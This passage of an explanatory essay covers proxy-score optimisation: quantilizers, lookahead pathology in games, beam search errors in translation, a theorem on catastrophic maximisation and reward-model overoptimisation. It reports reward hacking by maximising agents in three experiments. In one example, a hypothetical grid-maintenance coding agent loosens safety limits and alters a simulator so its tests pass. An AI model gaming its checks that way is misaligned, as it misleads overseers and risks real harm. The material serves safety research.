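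In the third case, only copying the demonstrators exactly guarantees that the agent's average result is acceptable whenever theirs is. Any other rule must choose some action more often than they do and another less often. If the first action does enormous harm and the second does as much good, the demonstrators' average can stay acceptable while the agent's becomes arbitrarily bad.

Carey argues that a fully general, autonomous task is likely to fall into the third case, because the actions of people or AI systems can bring enormous benefits as well as enormous harms. Quantilizing suits more limited tasks, where a modest improvement on human performance is enough and everything important appears either in the score or in what the demonstrators do. The agent must also not make large unmeasured benefits less frequent, and higher-scoring demonstrations must be enough of an improvement on the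 average one to justify departing from it. Carey leaves open whether any important tasks meet all these conditions.

These results concern the worst case, so a rule without a guarantee may still work well. That depends on the errors that actually occur.

### Three experiments

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the score differed from the true aim.

- In Mountain Car, a car starts between two hills and should reach a finish line quickly. The score rewarded it for being far to the right at each moment.
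- In Hopper, a simulated robot should stay upright and move forward. The score measured how far it leaned forward at the ankle.
- In Video Pinball, the player should score points without a trick that keeps the ball bouncing between two bumpers indefinitely. The score was the ordinary game score, which the trick increases.

Human players provided 901 recordings for Mountain Car, 3,835 for Hopper and 380 for Video Pinball. Carey ranked the recordings by score and trained networks to imitate only the top fraction, which ranged from one half to one hundredth. For comparison, other networks imitated all the recordings, and reinforcement learning agents learned to maximise the score.

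All three maximising agents exploited the score. The car stayed on the right-hand hill and didn't finish, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers achieved better true results than the maximisers on every task.

The quantilizers compared less favourably with ordinary imitation. In Hopper, imitating the top 1% of recordings worked much better than imitating all of them, but imitating larger top fractions did not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The claim in the paper's abstract that quantilizing outperformed the baselines therefore holds only against the maximisers.

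The pattern of results also doesn't match the theory. The quantilizers had a guarantee only in Video Pinball, because the game score there can overstate true value but can't understate it. Their clearest success was in Hopper, where they had no guarantee. Carey expected that success because the highest-scoring Hopper recordings were also truly better, so imitating them was sensible with or without a guarantee.

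Carey gives two reasons why practice may depart from theory. The agent sees a limited sample of demonstrations rather than the whole base distribution, and the trained network only approximates the quantilizer. The first problem gets worse as q shrinks. For example, the top 1% of 380 pinball recordings is only about four games. In Video Pinball, the quantilizers' game scores didn't clearly rise as q fell, which suggests that the networks had trouble reproducing the better games. The experiments are good evidence that maximising these scores was a mistake, but much weaker evidence that quantilizing improves on imitation, because each setting had only five training runs and most of the data came from a few players.

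LessWrong's *Quantilization*, a reference page last edited in 2024, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. In a discussion on Forethought's newsletter, a reply to a reader describes how to train one as an open problem. An agent that can draw options from the base distribution and score them needs no special training, because it can accept the first one whose score passes the threshold. Training matters when drawing enough options to find one that passes would take too much computation for each decision.

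### The need for a safe base distribution

A quantilizer multiplies the harm of its base distribution by up to 1/q, so the base distribution must be safer than the agent needs to be. If an agent uses q = 0.001 and can tolerate a 1% chance of disaster, at most one in 100,000 options from the base distribution can be disastrous. To be 95% confident of this from testing alone, someone would have to test about 300,000 random options and find no disasters.

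Random choice does not help if most of the options are dangerous. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) mathematically analyses several decision rules, including quantilizers with a base distribution that treats every outcome as equally likely. Such a distribution contains no information about which outcomes people would consider normal. If most high-scoring outcomes involve gaining power, a random choice among them will usually involve it too.

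Human behaviour is a more promising source. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post, suggests training a generative model, such as a language model, on what people write and do. An agent could then ask the model how a good person would carry out a task, sample several answers and keep one of the best. The post notes that the model might instead imitate someone who only thinks they are a good person.

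Asking the model to imitate an extremely capable person would give better answers but also increase the danger. The model might imitate a biologist whose beneficial invention also makes it easier to engineer a pandemic. Selecting more strictly by score has the same drawback. With enough samples, the agent may find the biologist's best idea, but it may also find the output of a deceptive AI that the model is imitating. The post concludes that quantilizing adds little to the underlying model, because whatever makes the agent more powerful also makes it more dangerous.

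A commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that don't use a generative model, in cases where the model is safe and mild selection is enough. They were never meant to make generative models safer. That seems right, and it fits the bound, which doesn't guarantee less harm than the base distribution. The commenter also thought that an unsafe base distribution is a more serious problem than any extra danger from selection. Another comment pointed out that the guarantee disappears if the score can overstate an option's value without limit.

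### Harm over many decisions

With one harmful option in 1,000 and q = 0.1, a single decision has up to a 1% chance of harm. Over 100 independent decisions, the chance of at least one harmful choice could reach 63%, compared with 9.5% for an agent that took the first option each time. If the harms add up, the expected total is still at most 10 times the base distribution's. But an agent that makes thousands of decisions may need a much larger q than one that makes only one.

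The bound can fail completely if harm comes from a combination of choices that are harmless individually. Suppose an agent chooses between left and right 20 times, the base distribution gives each an equal chance, and exactly one sequence of 20 choices ends in disaster. Choosing at random leads to this sequence about once in a million attempts. But if the direction that leads towards the disaster has the higher score at every step, a quantilizer with q = ½ picks it every time and always reaches the disaster, even though it never makes any single choice more than twice as likely as the base distribution does.

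The agent could avoid this by treating the whole sequence as one option. With q = ½, it would then reach the disaster at most about twice in a million attempts. But it would have to plan everything in advance, and its score would be lower. For example, suppose an agent makes two choices, each with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. If it picks at random from the top eighth for each choice separately, the two scores add up to 1.875 on average. If it picks at random from the top eighth of all pairs, they add up to 1.67 on average. Picking among pairs makes no pair more than 8 times as likely as before, while picking separately makes some pairs 64 times as likely.

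MIRI acknowledges in its announcement that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Satisficers have the same problem, because accepting the first good option at every step amounts to quantilizing each step separately.

### Acceptable options found by an optimising search

A satisficer behaves like a quantilizer only if it draws options from the base distribution. Suppose an agent in Gans's example uses the threshold of 0.60 but examines outputs in descending order of score. It accepts the first output it examines, the poor one, which scores 0.64. The agent's average true value is then 0.4, the same as a maximiser's, whereas random draws with the same threshold give 0.880.

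Many real search methods are partly like this. A route-finding program that stops as soon as it finds a tour of under 190 minutes has usually been making changes that reduce travel time. The tours it examines have already been selected by score, so the fraction that pass is a poor guide to how unusual an accepted tour would be among those that drivers suggest. The bound still applies if the program's own proposals are the base distribution, but nobody has a reason to trust those proposals. A planner who wants the protection needs to have the drivers suggest routes and use the formula only to accept or reject them.

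The agent might also meet its threshold by handing the decision to a maximiser. According to the announcement, a quantilizer would rarely do this if the action were very unusual under its base distribution.

### Is a quantilizer just an optimiser with a short output?

Some critics argue that quantilizing amounts to the familiar precaution of letting a powerful optimiser communicate only a few bits of information. For example, if an optimiser has a fixed list of 1,024 options drawn at random from the base distribution, it can pick the best one with ten bits, which are enough to identify any item on the list. Its choice will usually score about as well as the choice of a quantilizer with q = 1/1,024.

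The same argument can also count against quantilizers if the options are something like random computer programs. A given n-bit program comes up about once in 2ⁿ draws, so a quantilizer with q somewhat smaller than 1/2ⁿ will score at least as well as the best n-bit program. If a short program could do great damage and still score highly, the quantilizer might well choose it. Critics who doubt that restricting an optimiser's output makes it safe conclude that quantilizing doesn't make it safe either.

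This is a good argument against using random programs as the base distribution. But it compares how well the two systems score, and their safety depends on what the bits select from. Suppose people try to make coffee by controlling a robot remotely, and succeed half the time. A quantilizer with q = ¼ over their attempts, which corresponds to an optimiser that can send two bits, should succeed nearly every time if the score is reasonable. It can make any mishap at most four times as common as it was under human control. A quantilizer over random motor commands would need an extremely small q, because nearly all such commands make the robot twitch on the floor. With q that small, the bound would permit almost any harm.

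The comparison also shows that this kind of selection takes a lot of computation. As *Quantilizers and Generative Models* notes, drawing about 1/q samples gains the agent only log₂(1/q) bits, so ten bits take about 1,000 samples and twenty take about a million. The post's author doubts that this can compete with using a larger model or training it for longer.

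## When more computation makes the decision worse

An agent can search harder with the same evaluation function by looking further ahead, keeping more candidates or computing the exact maximum. Researchers found around 1980 that this can lead to worse choices in some games, and in the late 2010s that it can do so in machine translation.

### Looking further ahead in games

A chess program that uses minimax search can't follow every line of play to the end of the game, so it looks a fixed number of moves ahead, scores the positions it reaches, and works backwards. On its own turn, it takes the highest score among the next positions, and on the opponent's turn it takes the lowest, because the opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the program.

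Looking further ahead can make a program's choice worse, although programmers used to assume it would always help. Researchers call this effect pathology. The Chessprogramming wiki recounts that when Don Beal built a simple mathematical model of minimax in 1980, he was surprised to find that values passed back up from deeper positions were slightly less trustworthy than scores given directly. In *Pathology on Game Trees*, Nau (1980) independently described an infinite class of games in which deeper search makes the choice more and more random.

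A simple game shows how more computation can make a decision worse. Suppose that every position is either won or lost for us, that each player always has two moves, and that the values of positions are independent. A position on our turn is won if at least one move leads to a won position. A position on the opponent's turn is won only if both moves lead to one. If 61.8% of the positions on our turn are won, the proportion won on each player's turn stays the same at every depth.

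Now suppose that we look two moves ahead, using a score that labels positions as won or lost and is wrong at random 10% of the time. If a position on the opponent's turn is truly won for us, we see this only if the score is right about both replies, so we misjudge it 19% of the time. If it is truly lost, we misjudge it about 7% of the time. A truly lost position on our turn leads to two lost positions and looks won to us if either of those looks won, which happens about 14% of the time. Truly won positions on our turn also look lost about 14% of the time. Scoring the original position directly would have been better, because the score is wrong only 10% of the time.

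The result reverses if all the positions that can follow from a given position share its true value:

| Moves looked ahead | Wrong, if true values are independent | Wrong, if true values are the same |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 14% | 3% |
| 4 | 19% | 0.3% |
| 6 | 25% | under 0.01% |

When related positions share the same true value, a single wrong score rarely matters. A truly won position looks lost only if the score is wrong for both positions we can move to. But this benefit depends on the errors being independent. If the score were wrong in the same way for all the related positions, looking ahead would leave the error rate at 10%.

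*An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (Nau, 1982) found the same contrast in two complete games. Judea Pearl invented one of them to study the efficiency of search. His game starts with a large board of randomly placed ones and zeros. One player cuts the board in half vertically and discards one half, the other does the same horizontally, and they alternate until one square is left. The player who moves last wins if that square is a one. A natural score for a position is the number of ones remaining.

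The other game has the same moves and the same score, but the board is filled differently, so that a strong position tends to lead to other strong positions. Nau called this an incremental game. The table shows how often a player 14 moves from the end picks the right move, when one of the two moves wins and the other loses:

| Moves looked ahead | Pearl's game | Incremental game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.1% | 87.7% |
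| 4 | 58.0% | 92.2% |
| 8 | 56.2% | 95.9% |
| 12 | 50.1% | 98.1% |
| 13 | 100% | 100% |

In Pearl's game, a player who looks 12 moves ahead chooses no better than chance. Looking one move further makes the choice perfect, because when only one move remains, the score leads to the same choice as the exact value would.

Pathology occurs in Pearl's game even though the score becomes much more accurate as the end approaches. A player who looks one move ahead is right 60% of the time with 14 moves left and 95% of the time with three left. *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing* (Nau, 1983) reports that Pearl showed that, in a certain class of games, the error must fall by more than half with each additional move of depth to avoid pathology.

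Having more moves to choose from makes the problem worse. In versions of Pearl's game that were six moves from the end, Nau increased the search depth from one move to four. With two options per turn, the share of correct choices rose from 81% to 83%. With six options per turn, it fell from 62% to 57%. Nau also proved that, under certain conditions on the score, searching deeper in games with enough options makes it increasingly likely that every move gets the same top score, which leaves the player no basis for choosing between them.

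Minimax goes wrong partly because it treats estimates as exact. The highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high, as in the optimizer's curse, and the lowest tends to be too low. Nau instead treated the scores as independent probabilities of winning and combined them by the rules of probability. His method removed the pathology in Pearl's game and chose the right move more often, but it beat minimax by only a small margin in a tournament of 3,200 games.

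### Why chess programs gain from depth

Chess programs do play better when they search deeper. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on games and reinforcement learning, notes that deeper search rarely makes play worse in practice, although minimax tends to amplify errors. *PureTD* (2026) describes a backgammon program with a learned evaluation function. The program's error rating fell from 0.80 without look-ahead to 0.40 with one move of look-ahead and 0.29 with two.

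Nau argues that chess programs escape pathology because neighbouring positions in chess resemble each other. A single move usually changes the board only a little, so a strong position tends to have strong successors. The two games in Nau's experiment differ only in how the board is filled, so they are good evidence that this kind of dependence can remove pathology, but weaker evidence that it is why chess programs escape it.

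Another reason, Pearl suggested, is that real games can end early. A checkmate's value is known exactly, so a deeper search finds more positions that need no estimate. *An Explanation of and Cure for Minimax Pathology* reports that a pathological game stops being pathological if each position has a high enough probability of ending the game. *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) attributes the effect to the models, and argues that treating the error in the score realistically is enough to eliminate it.

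These explanations are compatible. *When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) examined which combinations of factors matter most. As Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) summarise in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, pathology is most pronounced when players have many moves, nearby positions have dissimilar values, and the score takes only a few distinct values. The 2010 study also found pathology in real games, namely in certain parts of chess and in variants of the board game Kalah.

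Chess positions may also be less alike than Nau's explanation suggests. Nguyen and Ramanujan sampled positions and used a strong chess engine to count the alternatives to a good move that would give the opponent the advantage. In 40–50% of the positions, more than 90% of the alternatives did. But they ignored draws and considered only which side the engine rated as better, so two nearly level positions could count as opposites. The figure probably overstates how often a single move decides a game.

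Their main concern is Monte-Carlo tree search, which contributed to the success of the Go program AlphaGo. It averages the results of many lines of play instead of taking the highest and lowest scores. Averaging can go wrong even if every score is correct. Suppose that each player has two moves and that only one of them ever preserves a win. If play continues at random after our winning move, we are winning in every position at our next turn, compared with half of the positions after our losing move. A turn later, the figures are 75% and 62.5%, and a turn after that, 69% and 66%. The deeper the averaged positions are, the harder it is to tell the two moves apart.

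Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that pathology occurs in such games when the search spreads its effort very evenly. Their proof needs an exploration setting of over 8,000 for a search of 1,000 positions, but programs typically use values around 1. They also found pathology in experiments on a range of artificial games, which makes the result more relevant to practice than the theorem alone would suggest.

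Pathology can also affect an agent that has no opponent. *Thinking Too Much*, a paper on pathfinding programs, calls it a practical problem for them, whereas research on games mostly tries to explain why it appears in theory but not in practice.

### Better search and worse translations

The neural translation programs of the late 2010s built a translation one word at a time. At each step, the model gave a probability to every possible next word and to a marker that ends the sentence. The score of a translation was the product of the probabilities of its words and its end marker.

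No program can list all possible translations, so these systems used beam search. After each word, the program keeps only the highest-scoring partial translations and extends them. The beam size is the fixed number of translations it keeps. A larger beam takes more computation and usually finds a translation with a higher score.

*Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) reported that larger beams improved translations up to a point, then made them worse. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a review, shows this pattern for an English–German model. Translation quality, measured by overlap with human translations, peaked at a beam size of 10, and larger beams produced translations that were too short.

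In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) computed the highest-scoring translation exactly. They could do this because each extra word multiplies the score by a probability, so the score never rises as a translation gets longer. Once the program has a complete translation, it can discard every partial one that already scores lower. The method is too slow for everyday use, but researchers can use it to check how well beam search does.

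Beam search failed to find the highest-scoring translation for more than half of the test sentences. But the highest-scoring translation was empty for more than half of them, so a search that always found it would have replaced some of beam search's translations with empty ones.

An empty translation can score higher than a good one. Suppose a good translation has 20 words, and the model assigns a probability of 0.7 to each word and to the end marker. The translation's score is the product of these probabilities, 0.7²¹, or about 0.0006. An empty translation consists only of the end marker, so if the model assigns a probability of 0.001 to ending the sentence immediately, the empty translation scores 0.001.

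A beam size of 10 would normally avoid this result. At the first step, at least ten opening words are likely to have a probability above 0.001, so the program drops the empty translation before the long ones have lost most of their score. A program with a very large beam keeps the empty translation and eventually selects it.

Researchers distinguish *search errors*, where the program misses the highest-scoring translation, from *model errors*, where the model gives a worse translation a higher score. Here the search errors often kept the model errors from doing harm, so the models looked better than they were. This was partly luck, because the most overrated translation looked unpromising at the first step. If it had started with common words, a narrow beam could have found it too.

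Changing the score is a more direct remedy. In the example above, taking the geometric mean over the words and markers gives the good translation a score of 0.7 and the empty one 0.001. The program can then search more without making this error, though it may make others.

Later research examined how well models rank many translations, rather than looking only at the top-scoring one. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) presents an exact method for finding a model's top-ranked translations and a method based on random samples, and uses both to compare models of different sizes and training methods. The earlier results remain a clear case of more thorough search lowering quality, but they don't show how current translation systems behave.

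### A capable agent with too little information

In games and translation, researchers knew the flaw in the score or could find it by experiment. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines what happens when a designer gives a very capable agent a score to maximize but cannot describe everything that matters.

In their model, the agent knows exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy, or plan of action, with the highest average score. The score depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about. True value lies between −1 and 1. Two benchmarks define what counts as a catastrophe:

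- The *contemporary value* is the best average true value that a policy can achieve if it contains no information about the environment or the designer's preferences. A robot with untrained controls, for example, will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but mostly harmless.
- The *primordial value* is the best average true value from a capable agent that maximises a score containing no information about either. A superintelligent robot that pursued an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world into something nobody wants.

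The catastrophe threshold lies between these benchmarks, and any average true value below it counts as catastrophic. (It is a level of true value, unlike a satisficer's threshold, which is a level of score.)

The information in a score can be measured by the number of bits it carries about true value. The designer must communicate at least that many bits. If the designer teaches the agent by choosing between pairs of outcomes, each choice supplies at most one bit.

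To see why a capable agent can fail, suppose that one outcome in 1,000 is good and worth 1, and the rest are worth 0. Each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being within the agent's reach, and the designer doesn't know in advance which ones will be. The designer correctly identifies 1,000 good outcomes and gives them the highest scores. The chance that the agent can reach at least one of them is about 0.1%. Otherwise, it takes the highest-scoring outcome it can reach, which the designer has never assessed and which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being good. The average true value is therefore about 0.002. To raise it to 0.5, the designer would need to identify about 690,000 good outcomes.

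Doing nothing might be worth 0.6 in the same world. The maximiser does much worse because it can reach strange outcomes that doing nothing would almost never produce.

Marklund and colleagues prove a general version of this. To keep a maximiser's average true value at or above the catastrophe threshold T, the score must carry at least

(1/A) × [T log₂(T/ε) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T)/(1 − ε))] bits

where A is the attainability of the easiest outcome to reach, meaning the average chance that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried. The number ε is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true value that goes with it. In the example, A is one in a million and ε is about 0.017. For T = 0.5, the expression in brackets is about 2 bits, so the score needs at least 2 million bits.

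The requirement depends far more on how attainable outcomes are than on how rare good ones are. It would rise to 2 billion bits if outcomes were 1,000 times harder to reach, but would only slightly more than double if good outcomes were 1,000 times rarer.

The paper's example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its score depends on how many outages occur and whether the code passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. This creates a risk of a catastrophic blackout. The designer could add a rule against each trick once someone noticed it, but there may be too many possible tricks to list in advance.

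### Do the assumptions hold?

The first version of the theorem assumes that the true values of different outcomes are independent. An agent that learned one blackout was bad would therefore learn nothing about any other blackout. People and learning systems can generalise much better than that.

Marklund and colleagues address this with a second theorem, in which they group outcomes into known sets whose members have the same true value. The formula stays the same, but A becomes the attainability of the set that is easiest to reach. If one set consists of futures in which the grid runs normally, and a capable agent can reach some such future 90% of the time, the requirement in the example falls from 2 million bits to about 2 bits.

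They argue that generalising is unlikely to help so much. They suggest that similar outcomes should be about equally attainable in a predictable environment, so a whole group may be no easier to reach than one of its members. This seems reasonable for small groups but not for large ones. An agent that can't reproduce one exact history of sensor readings can often reach another history in which the lights stay on.

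A safe score could still be hard to write even if the requirement were low, because the theorem gives only a minimum. The designer would still have to convey what "runs normally" means well enough to exclude an altered simulator.

The theorem also assumes that true values are unrelated to which outcomes are possible, and that the designer uses no knowledge of the environment to construct the score. Real designers know a good deal about the systems they work with, so they can focus on the outcomes an agent is likely to reach. They can also correct the score as they watch the agent work. The paper acknowledges that this could make the designer's task easier, but its theorems cover only a score fixed in advance.

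The theorem is also limited to scores that depend only on outcomes. In the example, doing nothing was worth 0.6, but the designer couldn't reward the agent for doing nothing. The theorem doesn't cover scores based directly on actions, such as how closely they match what people do. The paper also assumes the large gap between the contemporary and primordial values. That gap is plausible for a powerful agent in a complex world, but the paper illustrates it and doesn't derive it.

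"Catastrophic" also has a broader meaning here than in ordinary speech. If the contemporary value is 0.6 and someone sets the threshold at 0.59, a result of 0.58 counts as a catastrophe. The threshold can be much lower, but then the score needs less information. In the example, guaranteeing an average of 0.1 instead of 0.5 reduces the minimum information from about 2 million bits to 140,000. The theorem is therefore a strong argument against unlimited maximisation in worlds that meet its conditions, but it doesn't show how closely our world resembles them.

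### How much limitation is right?

Marklund and colleagues also prove a theorem, which they call Goldilocks' Law, showing that a limited agent can do better than the contemporary value. The agent starts from a base distribution that gives equal probability to each of the best uninformed policies. It then selects by score under the same KL divergence penalty that developers use to train language models. They write λ for 1/β, so the agent selects harder when λ is larger. The theorem applies when there are finitely many policies and outcomes, and when some of the starting policies sometimes turn out better than others. Under these conditions, however few bits the designer can communicate, the agent beats the contemporary value for some score within that limit and some λ above zero.

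When λ is barely above zero, average true value changes at a rate equal to the covariance between score and true value under the base distribution. In the proof, the score is a small fraction of the true value plus independent noise, so this covariance is positive on average and a little selection raises average true value.

This shows that a useful score exists, but the designer's own score may not be useful. In Wahi's example with five outputs, the covariance is about +0.10 for score A but −0.03 for score B, so the best λ for score B is zero.

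The improvement may also be very small. If the true values of the starting policies have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the score is a tenth of the true value plus noise, true value initially rises by only 0.001 per unit of λ.

The theorem doesn't give the best λ either. The average true value of this rule's choices under Wahi's score A peaks at about 0.67 when λ is around 6, and is 0.40 when λ is 20. Finding the peak requires knowing the true values of at least a sample of choices. A designer could raise λ gradually and check the results at each step, but this is safe only if a bad result is tolerable and the designer can recognise it.

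Limiting λ also differs from limiting computation. A tight time limit would not have kept the fast route-finding program close to the routes that drivers choose. An agent can also spend a great deal of computation estimating the consequences of its actions and still stay close to the base distribution. A designer who wants this theorem's protection has to restrict how far the agent's choices depart from the base distribution, however much computation the agent can use.

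## What happens when AI outputs are selected with learned scores

Experiments can partly show how far a rule can depart from its base distribution before true value falls. Language models suit these experiments because they can produce thousands of answers to the same question, and a second model can score them all.

### How a reward model gets its scores

Nobody has a formula for the quality of an answer, so developers estimate it from people's choices. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), describes the usual method. People see two answers to the same question and pick the better one, which is often much easier than writing an ideal answer. Developers then build a reward model by replacing a language model's last layer with one that outputs a single number, called the score, and training the model so that its scores predict people's choices.

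The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, turns two scores into a prediction:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

If A leads by one point, the formula predicts that people will prefer it 73% of the time. A lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. Since the formula uses only the difference between two scores, adding 100 to every score would not change its predictions. The scale therefore has no natural zero, and researchers must choose one before comparing scores with true values.

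In an example from the survey, someone asks who the president of South Africa is. One answer is "Jacob Zuma". The other is Cyril Ramaphosa, with a warning that political positions can change and a suggestion to check a recent source. The person preferred the second answer, which is more up to date but also longer and more cautious. This comparison alone can't show which of these features mattered, and a reward model that rewards length will overrate long answers elsewhere.

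Developers can then apply best-of-n to the language model's answers, which leaves the model unchanged, or use reinforcement learning to make the model more likely to write high-scoring answers, usually with the KL divergence penalty described earlier.

### The divergence of best-of-n

If no two answers tie, the KL divergence of best-of-n from the base distribution depends only on n:

KL divergence = ln n − (n − 1)/n

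To see why, let u be the fraction of the base distribution that scores below a given answer. For a single random draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the highest of n draws, u has probability density n uⁿ⁻¹, so best-of-n is n uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as a single draw to produce an answer at rank u. The divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over best-of-n answers, which is ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u, and that average is −1/n.

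| n | Best-of-n (nats) | Threshold passed by one answer in n (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 2.30 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 4.61 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 6.91 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 11.00 |

Best-of-n and the threshold rule examine the same number of answers on average, but the threshold rule diverges further from the base distribution, by up to one nat. Under both rules, each additional nat of divergence requires about 2.7 times as many answers. The formula for best-of-n overstates its divergence when the same answer can turn up repeatedly. In Wahi's example with five possible outputs, best-of-8 diverged by 1.1 nats, while the formula gives 1.2.

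### A large model in place of human judges

Later studies build on the measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Measuring true value precisely would have taken a huge number of human judgements, so the OpenAI researchers replaced people with a reward model that had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They called this the "gold" model and treated its score as the true value.

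Gao and colleagues used the gold model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons, and then selected answers by the smaller models' scores. They could find the true value of any answer by running the gold model.

As selection became stronger, true value first rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues described the gain over unselected answers with two curves, where d is the square root of the KL divergence:

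- Best-of-n: gain = d × (α − β d)
- Reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β ln d)

Researchers estimate the constants α and β from the data. Roughly, α measures how much selection helps at first, and β measures how quickly errors in the score reduce the benefit. The second curve probably doesn't hold for very small d, because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero.

For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). With invented values of α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the peak is at d = 3, or 9 nats of divergence, which takes about 22,000 answers and brings a gain of 0.9. If β is 0.15, the peak is at 4 nats, which takes only about 150 answers, and the gain is 0.6. Even then, best-of-n would have to draw about 24 million answers per question to lose the whole gain, so the computation it needs gives some protection against a bad score. Reinforcement learning lacks this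 protection, and without a penalty, its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on up to 60,000. The curve predicted the new results well, which is better evidence than a good fit to data the researchers had already seen.

True value would have kept rising if the errors had been normally distributed and independent of it. Gao and colleagues think it fell mainly because strong selection finds answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers might always be better in the training data, but stop being better past a certain length. In other experiments, the researchers had seen trained models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

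Larger reward models had a smaller β, so true value peaked later and higher. Training on more comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance at predicting the gold model's choices. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times was no better than training on them once.

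When the model that wrote the answers had 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion, selection improved the answers less, because they were better to begin with. But true value peaked at almost the same divergence for both models, so using the larger one did not allow the score to be optimised much further before true value began to fall.

In the experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve true value and to reduce it again, so a limit on divergence that suits one method may not suit the other. A penalty on divergence worked much like stopping training early. It did not raise the true value that reinforcement learning achieved at a given divergence, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings.

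All of this concerns how well one model can learn another model's preferences. If the gold model scores a confident falsehood above a cautious truth, the experiment counts the falsehood as better. The gold model and the smaller ones also have the same basic design and may share mistakes that people would notice. The main experiments used one environment, in which language models follow a wide range of written instructions, though the researchers saw similar-looking results in a second.

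Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found overoptimisation in methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. They measured true value by how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers. The reinforcement learning curve fitted their results well, but a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n curve, fitted about as well. The evidence therefore seems stronger for the rise and fall in true value than for either formula. Correcting for answer length did not solve the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

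### How much selection the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (September 2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias propose one and use it to argue that the limit on divergence should depend on how many comparisons the developer has.

In their model, the true values of possible answers are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ. A fraction p of all possible answers suits any given question. With M comparisons and a limit of K nats on the divergence, no selection rule can gain more on average than

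σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The first limit, K, applies because a rule that stays close to choosing blindly can't gain much. The second limit applies because M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, and only about 2pM of those suit the question. The comparisons give no information about the other answers. Even an agent that knew the true value of each of these 2pM answers could do no better than pick the best one. Aouad and colleagues construct cases with gains of this order, including some where the comparisons contain random mistakes.

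The developer should therefore let K grow in line with ln(pM). Best-of-n has a divergence of about ln n − 1, so the number of answers worth drawing grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. The gain grows much more slowly. If pM rises from 1,000 to 10,000, the largest gain the data can support rises only from 3.9 to 4.5 standard deviations.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). They then selected among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions and recorded how high true value rose before it stopped improving. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80% for √M and 57% for M.

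However, a curve based on ln M explained 99.0% of the variation, and a statistical test could not distinguish it from √(ln M) for the smallest model. The test favoured √(ln M) for the two larger models when the gold model's choices contained no added noise. With enough noise to reverse about a third of the choices, √(ln M) explained about 95–96% of the variation, and ln M did slightly better for the smallest model. Each fit used only ten reward models, so the experiments support rapidly diminishing returns from extra comparisons much more strongly than they support the square root.

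The theorem also doesn't explain why true value falls after the peak. To prove that a large gain is possible, Aouad and colleagues use an ideal score, which is an answer's average true value given all the comparisons. This is the kind of corrected estimate that removes the optimizer's curse, and loosening the limit on divergence can never reduce the average true value of answers chosen with it. The fall must therefore come from errors in real reward models that are absent from this ideal score.

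The fits concern the height of the peak, so they don't directly test the advice about how to set K. No people judged the answers, and Aouad and colleagues approximated the effect of reinforcement learning by reweighting a fixed set of answers rather than training any language models with it.

### Finding the best number of draws

A developer needs to know where true value peaks for their particular reward model. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem that would make the peak easier to find. According to the theorem, as n increases, average true value under best-of-n either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction exactly once.

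Average true value does not, in general, change direction at most once as the number of draws grows. Suppose that the bottom half of answers by score are worth 0, the next 49% are worth 1, the next 0.99% are worth 0, and the top 0.01% are worth 1. The average true value of the highest-scoring answer is then 0.49 with one draw, 0.92 with eight, 0.06 with 500 and over 0.99 with 100,000, so it rises, falls and rises again. The proof is wrong because it applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with the number of draws. The conclusion does hold if true value changes direction at most once as the score rises, as it does when only the highest scores are misleading.

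Khalaf and colleagues find the peak with a method they call HedgeTune:

1. Collect a sample of answers, with both a score and a true value for each. The true values might come from a judge that is too expensive for everyday use.
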